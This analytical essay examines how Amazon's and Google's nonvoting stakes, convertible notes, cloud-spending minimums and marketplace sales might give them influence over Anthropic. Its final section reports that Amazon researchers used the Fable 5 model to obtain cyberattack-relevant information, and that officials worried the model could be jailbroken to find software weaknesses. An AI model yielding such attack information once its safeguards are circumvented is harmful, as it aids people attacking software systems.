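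Merger law cannot fully explain why the stakes were nonvoting. FTX received nonvoting stock six months before Google signed its side letter, and a cryptocurrency exchange buying into an AI company raised no obvious competition problem. Nonvoting stock did not keep regulators away from Google either, since the CMA investigated its stake and the Justice Department tried to force a sale. Google may also have had little use for votes. Chris Nicholson, a venture capital investor, told The New York Times that a company with Google's cash "can bet on multiple horses", and Google does not need to help choose Anthropic's directors to profit from such a bet.

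Anthropic may have wanted nonvoting stock to keep Google out of its decisions, and Google may have accepted it to avoid intervention by regulators. The arrangement protects Anthropic equally well whatever the motives. But if voting rights would mostly have brought Google legal trouble, its willingness to go without them is weak evidence of how much influence it expected to have.

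## Amazon's stake, and influence through cloud contracts and funding

Amazon is Anthropic's largest outside investor, but it has no vote or board seat. Until 2025 it owned no Anthropic stock, because it had invested through loans. Its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), rents computing power to Anthropic and sells access to Claude through a service called Bedrock.

### From loans to nonvoting stock

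Amazon invested $1.25 billion in September 2023 and $2.75 billion in March 2024. By the end of 2025 the total had reached $8 billion, all in convertible notes, according to the *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* in Amazon's 2025 annual report.

Amazon converted some of the notes in the first quarter of 2025, more in the third quarter, and more in early 2026. Each time it received nonvoting preferred stock, whose owners usually get paid before common stockholders if a company is sold or wound up. At the listing this stock became nonvoting Class N shares, so Amazon never held a vote.

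The notes became very valuable because Amazon had fixed their conversion prices early. The earliest notes convert at only about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on when Amazon bought them, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). Investors at the listing paid $83 a share.

The values for 2024 and 2025 below come from Amazon's annual report. Fortune (2026) and the investing site INDmoney took the next two sets from later Amazon filings. The last set comes from *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026), which calculates the value of Amazon's holding at the listing price.

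| Date | Nonvoting stock | Convertible notes |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | None | $13.8 billion |
| End of 2025 | $14.8 billion | $45.8 billion |
| March 2026 | $32 billion | $42.2 billion |
| June 2026 | $92.5 billion | $97.9 billion |
| November 2026 | $161 billion | $128 billion |

In April 2026 Amazon invested another $5 billion in Anthropic and said it might add up to $20 billion over time. The deal valued Anthropic at $350 billion before the new money, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon to Invest an Additional $5 Billion in Anthropic* (2026). Other investors had accepted a $380 billion valuation in February, and some had since offered to invest at more than $800 billion. Amazon's $5 billion was worth about 1.4% of the company at a $350 billion valuation, but would have been worth only 0.6% at $800 billion. The two companies may have settled the price before the higher offers arrived.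 If they didn't, the discount suggests that Anthropic badly wanted something from Amazon besides cash, most likely computing power.

Some of Anthropic's later funding also depends on Amazon's computing capacity. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a newsletter series by Cape Fear Advisors on the company's finances, describes a credit facility (a standing right to borrow) that opens in steps as Amazon delivers capacity and expires in May 2029, 30 months after the listing. Amazon also had an option to invest up to $5 billion more. It may have already used that option, since EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026) puts its total investment at $18 billion, $5 billion more than the original $8 billion and the April payment combined.

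According to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, which would reward quick releases. Amazon's milestones, by contrast, depend on Amazon's own deliveries, so they give Anthropic no such reason to hurry. But if Amazon delivered late, Anthropic would be short of both computers and credit. Outsiders can't tell how likely a late delivery is, because the capacity amounts are blacked out in the public copies of the contracts, as are Google's revenue targets.

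### A 12% limit that Amazon can waive

Amazon kept most of its notes at the listing. Its contract lets it convert them only while its stake in Anthropic stays at or below 12%. Yet according to the final prospectus, it held 14.6% after the listing and would have held 23.6% if it had converted every note.

The 12% limit and the 14.6% figure are probably percentages of different totals. Another instalment of Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (2026) reports that Amazon held 1.94 billion shares after the listing, of which 293 million came from notes that converted that day. The other 1.64 billion already made up 12.4% of the 13.22 billion shares outstanding, so Amazon could not have converted any notes if the limit used that total.

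For 1.94 billion shares to equal 12%, the total would have to be about 16.1 billion. The total used for the limit therefore seems to include some shares that Anthropic has promised but not yet issued, such as those due to employees. Cape Fear Advisors counts 18.1 billion shares with all of these included, so there are enough to reach 16.1 billion.

Anthropic states in the prospectus that "Amazon has elected not to waive" the limit, so Amazon evidently could have waived it. Anthropic may have wanted the limit when the two companies negotiated it, but a limit that Amazon can waive gives Anthropic little protection from Amazon.

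The cap also delays conversion but doesn't prevent it. The remaining notes cover 1.55 billion shares and convert at the end of each quarter as room opens up under the cap. Room opens up when Anthropic issues shares to others or Amazon sells some of its own. Amazon could sell Class N shares to outsiders, who would get voting rights with them, and then convert more notes to replace the shares it sold.

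Amazon's unconverted notes favour the mission in one small way. Amazon is only a creditor on those notes, so the directors' duty to weigh stockholders' interests does not cover them. But Amazon still gains from a rise in Anthropic's share price almost as if it had converted them all, because the notes convert into a fixed number of shares as long as the price stays well above the conversion price.

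The limit now looks more useful to Amazon than to Anthropic's mission. Amazon has a plausible accounting reason to keep it. Under the policies in its annual report, Amazon leaves changes in the notes' value out of its reported profit until conversion, but includes changes in the value of listed shares. If Anthropic's share price fell by 10%, the unconverted notes would lose about $13 billion in value without reducing Amazon's reported profit. Amazon may also prefer not to own almost a quarter of a company whose partnerships regulators have already investigated.

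### The UK inquiry into Amazon

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) closed its Amazon inquiry in September 2024, two months before it cleared Google's partnership with Anthropic. The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* explains that the deal was too small to review because Anthropic's UK turnover did not exceed £70 million and the two companies together did not account for 25% of the supply of any product or service in the UK. The CMA therefore never decided whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic, and its later finding that Google lacked such influence doesn't apply to Amazon.

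The decision lists some of Amazon's rights. Amazon could consult with Anthropic and advise it on significant business issues, much as Google could. Anthropic also had to notify Amazon first of any potential change of control, to give Amazon time to make a counteroffer.

That right could deter other buyers, who might spend months preparing a bid only for Amazon to top it. Amazon therefore had some influence over who might own Anthropic, though it could not vote on a sale or use the right to block one. If the right survived the listing, it matters less now, because the founders can vote down a sale they dislike.

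The partnership's contracts for computing power, for selling Claude on Bedrock and for using Claude in Amazon's own services were all non-exclusive. But Anthropic had agreed to build, train and run future models on Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia chips, and to help develop later versions. Switching could therefore take months of engineering work even though the contracts allowed it.

### Influence through computing power and sales

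The main objection to relying on nonvoting stock is that an investor can still pressure a company through money, computing power or access to customers. Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board in 2023, but it helped get Sam Altman reinstated by offering jobs to him and any employees who wanted to follow him.

In 1997, Microsoft bought $150 million of nonvoting stock in Apple, a deal that Lichtenberg compares with Anthropic's. As part of the same agreement, Apple made Microsoft's web browser the default on its computers, so Microsoft got a product decision it wanted through a contract.

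According to the prospectus, Anthropic's contracts with its two largest investors require it to pay Google at least about $121.3 billion from spring 2026 to July 2033, and Amazon at least $110 billion from spring 2026 to April 2036, "regardless of actual usage". Together, these minimums average about $27.5 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). At that rate, the two minimums would take about 40% of its annual revenue.

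These bills could affect a safety decision even if nobody at Amazon or Google asked for anything. If Anthropic held back a new model for six months, it would lose sales and still owe the minimum payments. However, it would face the same pressure if its suppliers had never invested.

A supplier can also choose whom to serve first when computing power is scarce. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that cloud providers may favour their own needs or those of other customers, "including competitors in which they have invested". If the contracts don't firmly guarantee delivery, a shortage could slow Anthropic's research without anyone breaking them.

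Anthropic relies on the same companies to reach customers. Sales through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft made up about 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. The share may have peaked. EconoTimes reports that it was 48% in the first half of the year, when revenue was $16.3 billion, which implies about 40% for the third quarter.

The marketplaces keep a fee on each sale, and Anthropic says they also give the cloud companies "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms". Amazon and Google could use that information to help their own models, Nova and Gemini, compete with Claude. They could also raise their fees or promote Claude less, though that would reduce their income from selling it.

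Anthropic acknowledges in the prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", and it calls the resulting conflicts of interest "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". Companies list even unlikely risks in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning doesn't mean that any of this has happened. It does show that Anthropic doesn't think the lack of votes removes the risk.

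US regulators had raised similar concerns earlier. In January 2024, Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, opened an inquiry into such partnerships. A year later, FTC staff published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They found that the deals required AI developers to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud services. They warned that the partnerships could make it harder for developers to change suppliers and could give cloud companies sensitive technical and business information. The staff did not accuse any company of breaking the law.

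Khan returned to the subject in the week of the listing, telling Axios that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" regulators had worried about. She is mainly concerned about competition, which overlaps only partly with Anthropic's mission. If Amazon learned what Claude's customers pay, for example, that would hurt Anthropic's business without directly changing which models it considered safe to release. A threat to withhold chips unless Anthropic released a model sooner would affect both its business and its safety decisions.

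### Why such a threat would be hard to make

Anthropic buys computing power from several companies that compete with one another. Rijo reports total commitments of $895.4 billion, about a quarter of which is the minimum Anthropic must spend with Amazon and Google. Anthropic also owes Microsoft at least $47.2 billion through June 2033, and Broadcom, a chipmaker, about $125.2 billion in rent over five years. Broadcom helps Google design its AI chips, so the lease may reduce Anthropic's reliance on Google less than it seems to.

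Other suppliers help Anthropic most when it has time to switch. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term computing power and made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter. It could evidently find a lot of capacity at short notice, but the price would hurt its finances if it had to replace Amazon's or Google's capacity quickly.

Competition among suppliers does not protect Anthropic from demands they all share, as with the investors' consultation rights. Seven of the suppliers, including Google, Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia, bought $26 billion of nonvoting stock at the listing, and they all gain when Anthropic trains larger models and buys more chips.

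Anthropic needs its investors' cash less than it used to. It expected to keep about $117 billion from the listing and the share sale to suppliers, according to Zinner, and Mowshowitz had counted $131 billion on hand in October. If it had spent none of that, it would have had about $248 billion, so Amazon would have little leverage in threatening to withhold a further $15 billion or so. But even $248 billion would cover less than a third of the computing commitments. Anthropic must pay for the rest out of future sales or new funding, so it remains under pressure to grow.

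Amazon's stake makes an open threat still less likely. At the listing price, its shares and notes were worth about $289 billion. If a dispute over chips knocked 10% off Anthropic's share price, Amazon would lose about $29 billion on paper, more than Anthropic's minimum payments to AWS over two and a half years. Because the stake also gives Amazon a strong interest in Anthropic's growth, it discourages sabotage more than it discourages pressure to sell more.

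The CMA found no veto rights in Google's contracts, and the rights it listed for Amazon don't include one either, though that list may not be complete. Without a veto or votes, neither company can overrule Anthropic's founders or replace them for refusing a request. Amazon and Google have to persuade the founders or make refusal expensive, and managers can refuse more easily when they know they will keep their jobs.

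### The Fable 5 shutdown

Amazon may have influenced the US government's decision in June 2026 to restrict access to Anthropic's latest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Citing national security, the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using the models, and Anthropic shut both down worldwide. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among the technology leaders who had raised concerns about the models with senior officials that week, according to Reuters' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (2026), which relied on one unnamed source.

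The Wall Street Journal reported that Jassy told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others that Amazon researchers had used Fable 5 to obtain information useful for cyberattacks, according to *Amazon CEO reportedly raised Anthropic model concerns before government crackdown* (2026). The government stated a similar concern, that people could "jailbreak" the model (get around its safeguards) and use it to find weaknesses in software, according to Arab News' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (2026).

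How much Jassy's warning contributed is uncertain, since others gave it too. An Amazon spokesperson told the Journal that governments often seek the company's advice on security risks, which does not establish whether officials approached Amazon first.

If the reports are right, they suggest that investors don't always want faster releases. Amazon had about $74 billion in Anthropic stock and notes at the end of March, and it also earned money from selling Claude, so a shutdown was likely to cost it money. But Amazon also sells competing models, which a shutdown could help. Or its researchers may have found a real danger, in which case a large investor pushed Anthropic toward more caution.

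The episode is weak evidence about Amazon's power inside Anthropic. Jassy would have had less reason to go to the Treasury Secretary if he could have had the models restricted by calling Dario Amodei, though he may have contacted both. Going to the government required a reputation that made officials listen, but no shares. The resulting order bound Anthropic regardless of who held its votes, so neither the founders nor the Trust could have protected the company from this kind of influence.
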